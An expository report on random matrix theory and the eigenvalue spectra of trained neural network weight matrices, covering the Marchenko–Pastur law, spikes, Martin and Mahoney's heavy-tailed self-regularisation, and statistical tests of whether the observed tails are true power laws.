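# Dyson Brownian motion and power-law tails in the weight spectra of trained neural networks

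## Weight matrices, their eigenvalues and what randomness predicts

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Most of what it has learned is stored in the weight matrices between them, which are tables of numbers that set how strongly each unit in one layer affects each unit in the next. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them. Every weight matrix has a set of eigenvalues, called its spectrum, and random matrix theory predicts that before training the spectrum forms a compact hump with a sharp upper edge. After training, many large networks have spectra with a long upper tail. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) fitted power laws to such tails and interpreted them as a sign that training by itself had steered the network towards solutions that generalize to new data. In a separate line of work from physics,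 *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (Aarts, Lucini and Park, 2024) described how the eigenvalues move during training, using Freeman Dyson's 1962 model of eigenvalues that move randomly and repel each other. It is not obvious that such motion produces power-law tails, and this report examines the connection between the two accounts.

### A matrix and its spectrum

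Let W be a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at least n. (A layer with fewer rows than columns can be transposed without affecting anything below.) Multiplying by W stretches some inputs more than others. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long. It leaves the perpendicular input (1, −1) unchanged. The stretch factors, 3 and 1, are this matrix's singular values.

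Guessing the right inputs only works for small examples. The general method is to find the eigenvalues of X = WᵀW, the n × n matrix of dot products between the columns of W. In this example, X has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its eigenvalues solve (5 − λ)² − 16 = 0, which gives λ = 9 and λ = 1, the squares of the singular values of W. Below, "spectrum" means the n eigenvalues of X, and their histogram is the empirical spectral density.

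The eigenvalues of X add up to the sum of the squared entries of W, so here 9 + 1 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 4. The sizes of the entries therefore determine the total, but how it divides among the eigenvalues depends on the entries' positions. If the same four numbers are rearranged into rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), every entry of X becomes 5 and the eigenvalues become 10 and 0.

### How training changes the entries

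Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are, and its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Because the gradient over all the data takes a lot of computation, each step uses a random batch of B examples and subtracts η times the batch's average gradient, where η is the learning rate. For a single weight, the batch average equals the true gradient plus a roughly Gaussian error with standard deviation √(v/B), where v is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. Each step therefore has a systematic part proportional to η and a random part of size η√(v/B). The systematic part takes about 1/η steps to cover a fixed distance, and over those steps the random parts build up a variance of about (1/η) × η²v/B = (η/B)v. The strength of the noise therefore depends on η and B through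 their ratio, η/B. Aarts and colleagues write the update in this form, with a separate Gaussian draw for every entry of W, and derive the motion of the eigenvalues from it.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Before the first step the entries of W are independent random numbers. Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967 what spectrum follows. Suppose that the entries have mean zero and the same finite variance, write σ² for m times that variance, and let m and n grow with the ratio r = n/m held constant. The spectral density then approaches

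ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2π r σ² λ), with edges λ± = σ²(1 ± √r)²,

and it is zero outside the edges. Nothing about the entries matters except their variance: Gaussian and uniform entries give the same curve.

In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its attention matrices measured 64 × 16, with starting entries uniform between −1/8 and 1/8. The entries therefore had variance (1/4)²/12 = 1/192, which gives σ² = 64/192 = 1/3, r = 16/64 = 1/4 and √r = 1/2. The lower edge is (1/3)(1/2)² = 1/12, about 0.083, and the upper edge is (1/3)(3/2)² = 0.75. The density between them peaks at 0.15, below the mean eigenvalue of 1/3.

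Many papers, including Martin and Mahoney's, divide X by m, so σ² in the edge formula becomes the variance of a single entry. The two edges in the example would then be 0.0013 and 0.0117. Dividing by m rescales every eigenvalue by the same factor and doesn't change the shape of the spectrum, including any tail exponent, but edges from different papers can be compared only after checking which normalization each paper uses.

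The law is exact only in the limit of infinite matrix size. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue scatters around the upper edge. Martin and Mahoney give the scale of this scatter as n^(−2/3), which is about 0.16 for n = 16 and 0.004 for n = 4,096. The edge is therefore blurred in the toy transformer and very sharp in a wide layer. An eigenvalue well beyond the edge of a wide layer's spectrum is strong evidence that the entries are no longer independent draws of the assumed kind.

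### Bulk, spikes and tail

The bulk is the part of a spectrum that fits the Marchenko–Pastur law. A spike is a single eigenvalue that stands apart above the bulk, and a tail is a continuous stretch of eigenvalues above it. A definite eigenvalue size separates noise from structure in a spectrum with spikes, but not in one with a tail.

A structure produces a spike only if it is strong enough. Suppose we add a signal θuvᵀ to the random 64 × 16 matrix, where u and v are unit vectors and θ sets the strength. The signal has rank one, meaning that its rows are all multiples of the same row. Alone, it would have one non-zero eigenvalue, θ². In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) worked out the spectrum of the sum for large matrices, assuming that the signal's directions are unrelated to the noise. If θ² is at most σ²√r, the largest eigenvalue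 stays at the upper edge of the bulk, just as it would with no signal. Above that threshold, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and settles at (σ² + θ²)(rσ² + θ²)/θ².

In the example the threshold is θ² = 1/6, or θ of about 0.41. A signal of that strength, spread evenly over the 1,024 entries, changes each by about 0.013. That is less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation of 0.072, so looking at weights one at a time would not reveal it. Even when a spike is visible, its singular vector only partly matches the planted one. At θ = 0.5 the formula puts the spike at 0.78, so close to the edge that the scatter in a matrix this small could hide it, and the squared overlap between the spike's 16-entry singular vector and the planted one is only 0.42. At θ = 1 the spike is at 1.44 and the squared overlap is 0.90. Below the threshold the overlap tends to zero.

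Applying this to a trained network means treating its weights as independent noise plus a low-rank signal. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) makes that assumption as a modelling device, not as a claim about trained networks in general. A bulk that matches the prediction for random weights also doesn't prove that a layer has learned nothing. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) give the example of a student network that learns to copy a teacher network with random weights. If the student has the same architecture as the teacher and copies it perfectly, its weight matrices pass every test of randomness even though they contain everything there was to learn.

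### Gaps between neighbours

The density describes where eigenvalues lie on the large scale, and it differs from one kind of random matrix to another. The gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues follow a far more general rule. To compare gaps from crowded and sparse regions, one first stretches the axis so that the average gap is 1 everywhere, a step called unfolding. For real symmetric random matrices the gap s then follows, very nearly, the Wigner surmise:

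P(s) = (π/2) s exp(−πs²/4).

The surmise vanishes at s = 0, so eigenvalues almost never coincide. For example, a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b has an eigenvalue gap of √((a − c)² + 4b²). The gap is zero only if a = c and b = 0, and meeting both conditions is much less likely than meeting one. Aarts and colleagues derive the surmise from two eigenvalues in their appendix on Dyson Brownian motion. The joint density is proportional to |x₁ − x₂| times a Gaussian for each eigenvalue. Integrating over the midpoint gives a density for the gap S proportional to S exp(−S²/4τ²), where τ is the width of the Gaussians. Dividing S by its mean, √π τ, gives the formula above.

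Gaps between independent points on a line would instead follow exp(−s). About 9.5 per cent of them would be shorter than a tenth of the average, compared with 0.8 per cent under the Wigner surmise.

Training can change the eigenvalue density without changing the distribution of gaps. Thamm and colleagues tested layers from fully trained image classifiers, ranging from networks with a few hundred units per layer to ones as large as AlexNet and VGG, and could not reject the Wigner surmise at the 5 per cent level for any of them. They also fitted a one-parameter family of curves, in which 0 corresponds to independent points and 1 to the surmise, and obtained values between 0.79 and 1.04. Gaps that follow the surmise are therefore not evidence for or against a heavy tail.

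### How fast a tail falls

A power-law tail has a density proportional to λ^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling λ divides the density by the same factor, 2^α, anywhere in the tail. No other form of decay has this property. The table gives the factor by which each of four densities falls when λ doubles.

| Density | From 10 to 20 | From 20 to 40 | From 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
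| Exponential, e^(−λ) | 22,000 | 490 million | about 10⁴³ |
| Truncated power law, λ⁻³e^(−0.1λ) | 22 | 59 | 176,000 |
| Log-normal (ln λ has mean 0, variance 1.325) | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| Power law, λ⁻³ | 8 | 8 | 8 |

On a plot with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line of slope −α and the other three bend downwards, though the bend may be slight. The log-normal in the table, whose variance was chosen to make it resemble the power law, matches it over the first doubling and is hard to tell from it over the second. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) warn in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that log-normal and truncated tails can be empirically indistinguishable from power laws. In a single layer, the only data for telling them apart are the eigenvalues in the tail.

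The exponent α also determines how far the tail extends. If the power law holds above some starting value, one in ten tail eigenvalues exceeds ten times that value when α = 2, compared with one in a hundred when α = 3.

### Two ways to get a heavy-tailed spectrum

One way to get a power-law tail in the eigenvalues is to fill the matrix with heavy-tailed entries. Suppose the entries are independent and the density of their sizes falls as |w| to the power −(1 + μ). A few entries are then much larger than the rest, and each produces an eigenvalue close to its square, w². This eigenvalue exceeds t when |w| exceeds √t, which happens with probability proportional to t to the power −μ/2. The density of large eigenvalues therefore falls as t to the power −α, with α = 1 + μ/2. For example, μ = 1 gives α = 1.5.

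Martin and Mahoney list this as the limiting density for all μ up to 4, but that range is too wide. When μ exceeds 2, the entries have finite variance and the limiting density follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. For μ between 2 and 4, unusually large entries still produce eigenvalues beyond the edge. The number of these eigenvalues grows with the size of the matrix, but their fraction of the spectrum tends to zero. A matrix of realistic size can still show a pronounced tail in this range, with an exponent that depends on its dimensions.

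The other way is to arrange ordinary entries so that they are correlated. In the 2 × 2 example, moving the same four numbers around changed the eigenvalues from 9 and 1 to 10 and 0. For a larger matrix, we can draw each row of W from a Gaussian distribution that makes the columns correlated and whose covariance matrix has a power-law spectrum. Every entry is then an ordinary Gaussian number, but if m is much larger than n, the spectrum of X reproduces the power law.

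Moving the entries of W to random positions shows whether a heavy tail comes from correlations among the entries or from huge entries. The shuffle destroys the correlations but keeps the values, so only a tail due to huge entries remains. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, apply this test to layers during training. They expect a shuffled layer to fit the Marchenko–Pastur law, and they call any eigenvalue that still lies far beyond the edge a correlation trap. The name is a little misleading, since such an eigenvalue comes from the values of the entries rather than correlations among them.

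Hodgkinson and colleagues, summarising earlier surveys of published models, report that trained weight matrices have heavy-tailed spectra but not heavy-tailed entries, which suggests that the entries are correlated. Martin and Mahoney take the formulas in their theory from matrices with independent heavy-tailed entries. They say explicitly that these matrices are a stand-in for a strongly correlated W, and that a heavy-tailed spectrum need not imply heavy-tailed weights. The formulas can describe the shape of a tail, but they don't explain how training produces one from entries that are not heavy-tailed.

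## Martin and Mahoney's observations of trained networks

Developers publish the weights of many successful networks, so anyone can compute each layer's spectrum without the training data. Martin and Mahoney did this for image classifiers distributed with the PyTorch software library and for language models from the AllenNLP library. They also trained a few small networks of their own. In their account of the results, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, training produces heavy-tailed spectra by itself, and such a spectrum is a sign of a well-trained layer.

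### Small networks and large ones

LeNet5 is a small 1998 network for reading handwritten digits. Martin and Mahoney retrained it until it correctly classified all of its training images and 99.25 per cent of its test images. They then examined its first fully connected layer, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. The layer's weight matrix is 2,450 × 500, so the spectrum has 500 eigenvalues. Most of them fit a Marchenko–Pastur curve with an upper edge at about 3.5. A little of the density extends past the edge, up to about 5, and several spikes lie between 5 and 25. Martin and Mahoney's formula for the random scatter of the largest eigenvalue gives about 0.02 for this matrix, so chance cannot account for the spikes.

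AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, has three fully connected layers. In the largest, which is 9,216 × 4,096, a Marchenko–Pastur curve can cover many of the eigenvalues, but beyond them the density declines gradually, with no visible edge, out to eigenvalues of about 30. In the middle layer, no curve fits even the bulk. Power laws fit all three layers well, with exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019), a short conference version, gives 2.25 for the last layer, but the table in the 2021 journal version lists that value for the middle one.

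The journal version lists exponents for 32 fully connected layers of image classifiers:

| Networks | Layers | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3 | 2.25 to 3.02 |
| VGG (six versions) | 18 | 1.95 to 3.03 |
| DenseNet (four versions) | 4 | 3.32 to 3.45 |
| ResNet (five versions) | 5 | 3.34 to 3.57 |
| InceptionV3 | 2 | 4.48 and 5.26 |

Twenty-seven of these exponents lie between 2 and 4. Just over 80 layers from the AllenNLP models, which handle tasks such as parsing sentences and answering questions about a text, have exponents in a similar range. In InceptionV3, the spectra of both layers have two humps, strong in one layer and faint in the other, and a power law describes them less convincingly. Martin and Mahoney suspect that its developers had not fully optimized it, which further training could test. In the other networks, they found that a power law, sometimes a truncated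 one, fitted better than a log-normal or an exponential, though later researchers dispute how conclusive such comparisons can be.

*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) extended the survey to nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 architectures. The fitted α was between 2 and 4 for 70 to 80 per cent of them and below 2 for another 10 to 20 per cent. A few exponents reached 10 or more, which may mean that a power law is the wrong description. The number of matrices overstates the amount of independent evidence. Most image classifiers consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and Martin and Mahoney split each of these layers into one matrix per filter position. A layer of 3 × 3 filters therefore counts nine times, and a single network can contribute thousands of matrices.

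*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) extends the work to more than 500 vision models and about 100 language models. *Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a set of slides from Martin's firm, Calculation Consulting, adds the language models Llama and Falcon and asserts that all large, well-trained modern networks show the pattern.

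### The 5+1 phases

Martin and Mahoney classify these spectra by treating W as the sum of a random noise matrix and a signal added by training. The spectrum passes through five phases as the signal grows. They call the scheme "5+1" because it also includes a sixth, pathological phase. They order the phases by the soft rank, which is the upper edge of the bulk divided by the largest eigenvalue. The soft rank is 1 for a random matrix and about 3.5/25 = 0.14 for the LeNet5 layer.

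In the random-like phase, the Marchenko–Pastur law fits the whole spectrum, and the largest eigenvalue is at the edge. In the bleeding-out phase, a small shelf of eigenvalues appears just above the edge because the signal is near the threshold for producing a spike. In the bulk-plus-spikes phase, of which LeNet5 is the standard example, one or more eigenvalues lie well above the edge while the rest still fit the law.

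In the bulk-decay phase, many eigenvalues lie above any plausible edge, and the density falls gradually away from the bulk where a random matrix would have a sharp cut-off. In the heavy-tailed phase, which includes AlexNet, the spectrum has no identifiable edge, and a power law describes it better than the Marchenko–Pastur law does. Martin and Mahoney set the soft rank to zero in this phase, but nearly all the matrix's eigenvalues remain above zero, so the layer is not a low-rank signal with the noise removed.

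In the extra phase, rank collapse, a large share of the eigenvalues falls to zero, and one or a few very large ones dominate the rest. Martin and Mahoney regard this as over-regularisation and say that an extreme penalty on the size of the weights can induce it. In one passage they say that an ordinary random matrix has a spike at zero whenever m exceeds n. This is a slip, because the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law for the n × n matrix X is above zero when m exceeds n, as they assume in their own appendix. In the released image classifiers, they found that 6 of 24 layers had a smallest singular value close to zero. The loss of rank ranged from a single eigenvalue to 15 per cent of the spectrum, and the rest of the spectrum still had a heavy tail.

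The boundaries between phases depend partly on judgement, and Martin and Mahoney call the scheme a visual taxonomy. They show one layer whose spectrum fits "bulk plus 9 spikes" if the edge is placed to match the end of the bulk. If the edge is instead placed to match the density just below the edge, the same spectrum is classified as a bulk with 9 eigenvalues bleeding out and 9 spikes. Not every layer goes through all the phases. The LeNet5 layer still had spikes when training ended, although the network classifies digits almost perfectly.

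### Borrowing from matrices with Pareto entries

For the heavy-tailed phase Martin and Mahoney needed a random matrix to compare with, as the Marchenko–Pastur law serves for the earlier phases. They chose matrices whose entries are independent draws from a Pareto distribution, which is a pure power law, with a density that falls as |w| to the power −(1 + μ). Physicists had studied such matrices since the 1990s. Their spectra fall into universality classes, meaning groups of random matrices that share the same large-scale behaviour whatever the details of their entries. All matrices with Gaussian or uniform entries belong to one class, for example. For Pareto entries the class depends on μ:

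| Class | μ of the entries | α for an infinite matrix, according to Martin and Mahoney | α fitted to a finite matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very heavy-tailed | 0 to 2 | 1 + μ/2 | Close to 1 + μ/2, even for n near 100 |
| Moderately heavy-tailed | 2 to 4 | 1 + μ/2 | aμ + b, where a and b depend on m and n |
| Weakly heavy-tailed | Above 4 | None (Marchenko–Pastur law) | No reliable value |

The first row rests on a theorem. According to *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026), Belinschi, Dembo and Guionnet proved in 2009 that for μ below 2 the spectrum tends to a heavy-tailed limit rather than the Marchenko–Pastur law. The second row applies the formula outside its valid range, since the true limit there is the Marchenko–Pastur law. Only the last column of that row still holds, as an empirical rule for matrices of realistic size.

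Most trained layers fall in that second row. To assign a layer to its class, one generates Pareto matrices of the same shape with different values of μ, fits α to each, and finds the μ that reproduces the layer's α. Martin and Mahoney compare AlexNet's last layer with a Pareto matrix of the same shape and μ = 2.5, and the two histograms look alike. The formula 1 + μ/2 would give α = 2.25, but the layer's fitted α is 3.02. The assignment therefore depends on how finite Pareto matrices behave, and the same α would correspond to a different μ in a layer of another shape.

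The Pareto matrix is only a stand-in for a trained weight matrix, because the trained weights themselves need not be heavy-tailed. *Heavy-Tailed Universality* shows how the two differ. In Pareto matrices, the sum of the squared entries falls as μ rises, because giant entries become rarer. In the layers of VGG11, the sum rises with α until α is about 3 and then levels off. Martin and Mahoney attribute the difference to the absence of any single giant entry in the trained matrices.

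That difference affects which results for Pareto matrices can be applied to trained ones. Besides the shape of the tail, Martin and Mahoney carry over a rule for the largest eigenvalue. An n × n Pareto matrix has n² entries, and the largest is typically of size n^(2/μ). Its square is n^(4/μ), so when X is divided by n, the largest eigenvalue grows as n^(4/μ − 1). Each step relies on one entry being much larger than the rest. Martin and Mahoney expect the rule to hold for trained matrices too because their spectra look alike, but the derivation does not justify this.

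Later summaries of the theory often skip μ and sort layers by α. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) classes layers as weakly heavy-tailed when α is above 6, heavy-tailed when it is between 2 and 6, and very heavy-tailed when it is between 1 and 2. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives a narrower range, 2 to 4, for well-regularised models. The early papers held that a smaller α is better, but the theory now puts the best value at 2 and associates lower values with overfitting. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) also notes that the observed optimum is not simply the smallest exponent.

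### Regularisation that nobody added

Regularisation is anything that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The textbook version, due to Andrey Tikhonov, adds to the loss a penalty of strength c on the squared size of the weights. In linear regression, this penalty multiplies the fitted weight along each independent direction in the data by λ/(λ + c), where the eigenvalue λ measures how much the data vary in that direction. With c = 1, a direction with λ = 100 keeps 99 per cent of its weight and one with λ = 0.01 keeps 1 per cent. The penalty therefore has little effect on directions with λ well above c but suppresses those with λ well below it.

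When a spectrum has spikes, Martin and Mahoney see the upper edge of the bulk as a similar scale. The "self" in self-regularisation refers to the fact that nobody chose the position of this edge. A heavy-tailed spectrum has no such edge, and they interpret this as a different kind of regularisation, in which the layer has learned correlations of every size.

The evidence that training does this unaided comes from Martin and Mahoney's small networks. They trained MiniAlexNet, a reduced version of AlexNet, on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Even with no penalty on the weights and no dropout (the random silencing of units during training), its first fully connected layer developed spikes within a few epochs, or passes through the data. The largest eigenvalue rose from about 3 to about 4. Adding a penalty or dropout pushed the spikes much further out, so these methods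 strengthened an effect that was already present. The large released networks provide less clear evidence because AlexNet and VGG were trained with both dropout and a weight penalty, and their finished spectra combine the effects of training itself with those of the added methods.

### The batch-size experiment

Martin and Mahoney then tested whether changing only the batch size could move a layer through the phases. They trained MiniAlexNet with batch sizes of 500, 250, 100, 50, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, kept the learning rate at 0.01, and pooled the eigenvalues from ten runs at each size. The spectrum of the first fully connected layer, which is 4,096 × 384, was random-like at batch sizes of 250 and above. It was in the bleeding-out phase at 100 and had well-separated spikes at 32. As the batch size decreased further, the spikes grew and spread and the bulk began to decay. At a batch size of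 2, the bulk almost reached the spikes and its curvature changed, which Martin and Mahoney describe as consistent with the heavy-tailed phase. The second layer, which is 384 × 192, passed through four of the five phases.

Test accuracy rose as the batch shrank, apart from a small reversal at the very smallest sizes. Researchers already knew that networks trained with large batches often generalize worse, and the experiment seemed to offer a reason. Martin and Mahoney proposed that a small batch lets training extract fine-grained correlations from the data that averaging over a large batch would wash out. In 2018 they wrote that the result "provides an explanation" of the gap, and in their 2019 conference paper they wrote that it demonstrates the cause. But in the 2021 version they wrote only that the results suggest an explanation, and said they were not making a strong causal claim. They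 also cited a large study by Shallue and colleagues, who found that batch size itself does not harm performance on new data when enough computation is available for tuning.

The caution is justified because changing the batch size also changed the number of training steps. With a fixed learning rate, reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 raises the noise ratio η/B from 0.00002 to 0.005, a factor of 250. It also raises the number of steps per epoch by the same factor, from 100 to 25,000 for CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, which gave the small-batch networks far more opportunity to move away from their starting weights. Consistent with this, training accuracy was roughly flat for batch sizes up to about 100 and fell beyond that, so the networks with random-like layers had also fitted their training data less well.

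Critics raised this worry early on, and Martin and Mahoney repeated the experiment with training ten times as long. They obtained substantially the same spectra, which makes simple undertraining a less likely explanation. However, a run with a batch size of 500 and ten times as many epochs still takes only a twenty-fifth as many steps as the original run with a batch size of 2. The experiment shows that changing a training setting can move a layer's spectrum from random towards heavy-tailed with the architecture and data unchanged, but it does not separate the effect of noise from the effect of a longer path.

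### The comparison with physical systems

The use of Pareto matrices comes from physics, where heavy-tailed distributions are a common model for strongly correlated systems. Near a phase transition, a disturbance in one part of a material can affect parts at any distance, and measured quantities follow power laws. Very different materials can have the same exponents, which physicists take as evidence of a common mechanism. Martin and Mahoney reason similarly that if layers from unrelated architectures have power-law spectra with exponents in one narrow range, some common mechanism may be at work in training. They call this heavy-tailed mechanistic universality.

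Their favourite candidate is self-organized criticality, a theory that Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987. The standard illustration is a sandpile, where grains falling one at a time build up a slope at which avalanches of all sizes occur, without anyone adjusting the slope. The batch-size experiment fits this theory poorly. MiniAlexNet developed something like a heavy tail only when Martin and Mahoney set the batch size to an extreme, whereas a self-organizing system should develop one under a wide range of conditions. They still cite the experiment as a sign of similarity, because batch size is part of the training process itself.

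The exponents also vary more than the comparison allows. Materials in one universality class share an exponent to within measurement error, but α ranges from 1.95 to 5.26 in the PyTorch networks. In *Heavy-Tailed Universality*, Martin and Mahoney say they cannot tell which mechanism, if any, is at work. Martin and colleagues add another possibility, SGD noise that multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, and say that one mechanism may not explain every case.

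### Inference from finished networks

The survey is strong evidence that large trained layers are far from random and that their spectra often have long upper tails. AlexNet's eigenvalues extend many times further beyond any fitted edge than random scatter would allow, and the same pattern appears in image and language models from different developers.

Explaining the pattern is harder, because released networks differ in many ways at once. AlexNet is much larger than LeNet5 and was trained on different data with a different algorithm, so comparing them cannot show which difference produced the tail. The VGG networks allow a closer comparison, since three of the six versions differ from the other three in using batch normalization, which rescales the activity of units within each batch. In the first two fully connected layers, α is lower with batch normalization in all six comparisons, by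 0.21 to 0.25. In the final layer it is higher in all three, by 0.16 in VGG11 and by nearly 1 in VGG16 and VGG19. The exponent therefore depends on how a network was built and trained, and the same change can raise it in one layer and lower it in another.

Published models are also a selected group, because developers rarely release their failures. A survey of them cannot show that bad networks lack heavy tails, even if it shows that good ones tend to have them. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports a case from controlled training in which replacing a standard normalization step in a language model raised the share of layers with α below 6 from 63.6 to 92.2 per cent, but also raised the loss on held-out text by 27.9 per cent.

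Even a genuine power law need not come from the dynamics of training. The slides from Calculation Consulting include a spectrum produced without a neural network, by latent semantic analysis, which applies a singular value decomposition to a table of word counts, here from newsgroup posts. A power law fits it very well, with α = 2.2, close to the values for AlexNet's first two layers. Language data can evidently have a heavy-tailed spectrum before any training, and a network might copy it. Alternatively, the noise in SGD might create the tail, or both might contribute. Telling these possibilities apart requires the eigenvalues at successive points during training, but most published models include only the final weights.

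## Whether the observed tails are power laws

The procedure used to fit the exponents in the previous section returns a value of α for any set of eigenvalues, including those of a random matrix, so a fitted α does not show that the tail is a power law. Tests so far give only limited support for a power law.

### Fitting the exponent

Martin and Mahoney use a method that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published in 2009. It estimates both where the tail begins and how fast it falls. Suppose the tail begins at λ_min and k eigenvalues lie above that point. If they follow a power law, their density is

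p(λ) = ((α − 1)/λ_min) (λ/λ_min)^(−α).

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the α that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. Multiplying the k densities together, taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

For example, with a cut-off of 2, the five eigenvalues 2.5, 3.2, 4, 8 and 20 become 1.25, 1.6, 2, 4 and 10 when divided by the cut-off. Their logarithms add up to ln 160, or 5.08, so α = 1 + 5/5.08 = 1.99. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√k, which is 0.44 here. Doubling the largest eigenvalue to 40 would lower α only to 1.87.

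To find the cut-off, the procedure tries each eigenvalue as λ_min, estimates α, and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the share of tail eigenvalues below any given size and the share that the fitted curve predicts. In the example, this distance is 0.20, because just below 2.5 the curve predicts a share of 20 per cent and the sample has none. The procedure keeps the cut-off with the smallest distance. This favours the power law because it discards whatever part of the spectrum fits badly. It can also leave very few eigenvalues in the tail.

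Estimates of α from few eigenvalues vary widely. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, trained 100 small networks on handwritten digits and fitted α to every layer. The standard deviation of α across networks was between 0.25 and 0.4 in the layers with 512 eigenvalues, and about 8 in the final layer, which has ten.

Large exponents are also hard to estimate, as *SETOL* (2025), a later statement of Martin's theory, acknowledges. Martin and Mahoney say that the method works reasonably well only for α between 1.5 and about 3.5. Both InceptionV3 exponents are above that range, as is more than half of the interval from 2 to 6 that later papers treat as normal for a well-trained layer.

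Some papers leave out the "1 +" and quote k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min), the Hill index, which is smaller than α by one. The Hill index describes how the share of eigenvalues above a given size falls, whereas α describes how the density falls. The name a paper uses does not always show which of the two it computes. The formula that Mason-Williams and colleagues print for α gives the Hill index, although the interval of 2 to 6 that they discuss refers to the density exponent. In *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) include the "1 +" in the measure they call "PL_Alpha_Hill".

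### Why short tails are hard to classify

The evidence for a power law is a constant slope on a log-log plot over a wide range of sizes, but most layers have too few eigenvalues to span such a range. The largest of k eigenvalues drawn from a power law is typically about k^(1/(α − 1)) times the lower cut-off. With α = 3, 50 eigenvalues in the tail span a factor of about 7, and 100 span a factor of 10. Spanning a factor of 100 would take 10,000, more than twice the total number of eigenvalues in AlexNet's largest layer.

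Over a tenfold range, a log-normal looks much like a power law. For example, a power law fitted to the values above 10 from the log-normal in the first section's table has α of about 3.3. Each value adds an average of only 0.005 to the log-likelihood of the log-normal relative to that of the power law, so 50 values would be only about 1.3 times as likely under the log-normal. The standard likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether such an advantage is larger than chance would produce, would need more than 1,000 values to favour the log-normal at the 5 per cent level in a typical sample. A truncated power law is also hard to detect, because the truncation mainly affects the few largest eigenvalues.

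The choice of alternative distribution therefore matters a great deal. In *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fitted power laws to the attention matrices of three small translation models and compared them only with exponentials. For one matrix, in the first layer of the encoder, the power law fitted better throughout training. This is good evidence of a tail heavier than exponential, but a log-normal tail could also have produced this result.

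### Tests on AlexNet, VGG19 and smaller networks

Thamm and colleagues tested the bulk and the tail separately. In the bulk, the gaps between neighbouring singular values followed the Wigner surmise, as the first section described. The variance in the number of singular values in longer stretches of the spectrum was also close to that of a random matrix. For a stretch expected to hold ten values, that variance is about 0.9, compared with 10 for independent points.

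They then looked at the singular vectors, whose entries follow a Gaussian distribution in a random matrix. In the fully connected layers they tested, most vectors were consistent with this, and the clear exceptions were among those with the largest singular values. This suggests that what the layer has learned is concentrated at the top of the spectrum, whatever the shape of the tail.

These tests can miss learning that barely changes the weights. Thamm and colleagues trained one network in this "lazy" way, and the spectrum of its second hidden layer was almost the same as before training. The network still classified 50.4 per cent of CIFAR10 test images correctly, against 55.2 per cent for the same architecture with ordinary training. When they subtracted the starting weights, structure appeared in the largest singular values of the difference.

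If the tail were a power law, the Hill index computed over windows of 20 neighbouring eigenvalues would be the same in every window. In AlexNet's middle layer and in a smaller network with 1,024 units in its first hidden layer, it varied between windows. In the last layer of VGG19, it was about 1 over a middle range but about 2 among the largest eigenvalues, so the density steepens from roughly λ⁻² to λ⁻³.

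They also tested the fit formally by generating 2,500 artificial samples from each fitted power law and counting how many lay at least as far from their own fitted curves as the real eigenvalues lay from theirs. They rejected the power law if fewer than 5 per cent of the samples did, or if a truncated power law fitted significantly better.

| Layer | Eigenvalues | α | p-value of the power law | p-value, truncated against pure | Power law rejected? |
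|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024-unit network, second layer | 512 | 2.51 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| MiniAlexNet, second convolutional layer | 300 | 2.14 | 0.96 | 0.36 | No |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 4,096 | 2.29 | 0.0004 | 0.36 | Yes |
| AlexNet, second | 4,096 | 2.25 | 0.0004 | 0.21 | Yes |
| AlexNet, third | 1,000 | 3.02 | 0.999 | 0.999 | No |
| VGG19, first fully connected layer | 4,096 | 2.27 | 0.001 | 0.14 | Yes |
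| VGG19, second | 4,096 | 2.19 | 0.0007 | 0.055 | Yes |
| VGG19, third | 1,000 | 2.07 | 0.059 | 0.001 | Yes |

Thamm and colleagues obtain the same exponents for AlexNet and VGG19 as Martin and Mahoney. Both groups also find that a truncated power law fits better in only one of those six layers, the last layer of VGG19. Their conclusions differ because Martin and Mahoney asked whether a power law fits better than the alternatives, while Thamm and colleagues also asked whether it fits well enough in absolute terms. A power law does not fit the four largest layers well enough, and truncation alone does not significantly improve the fit.

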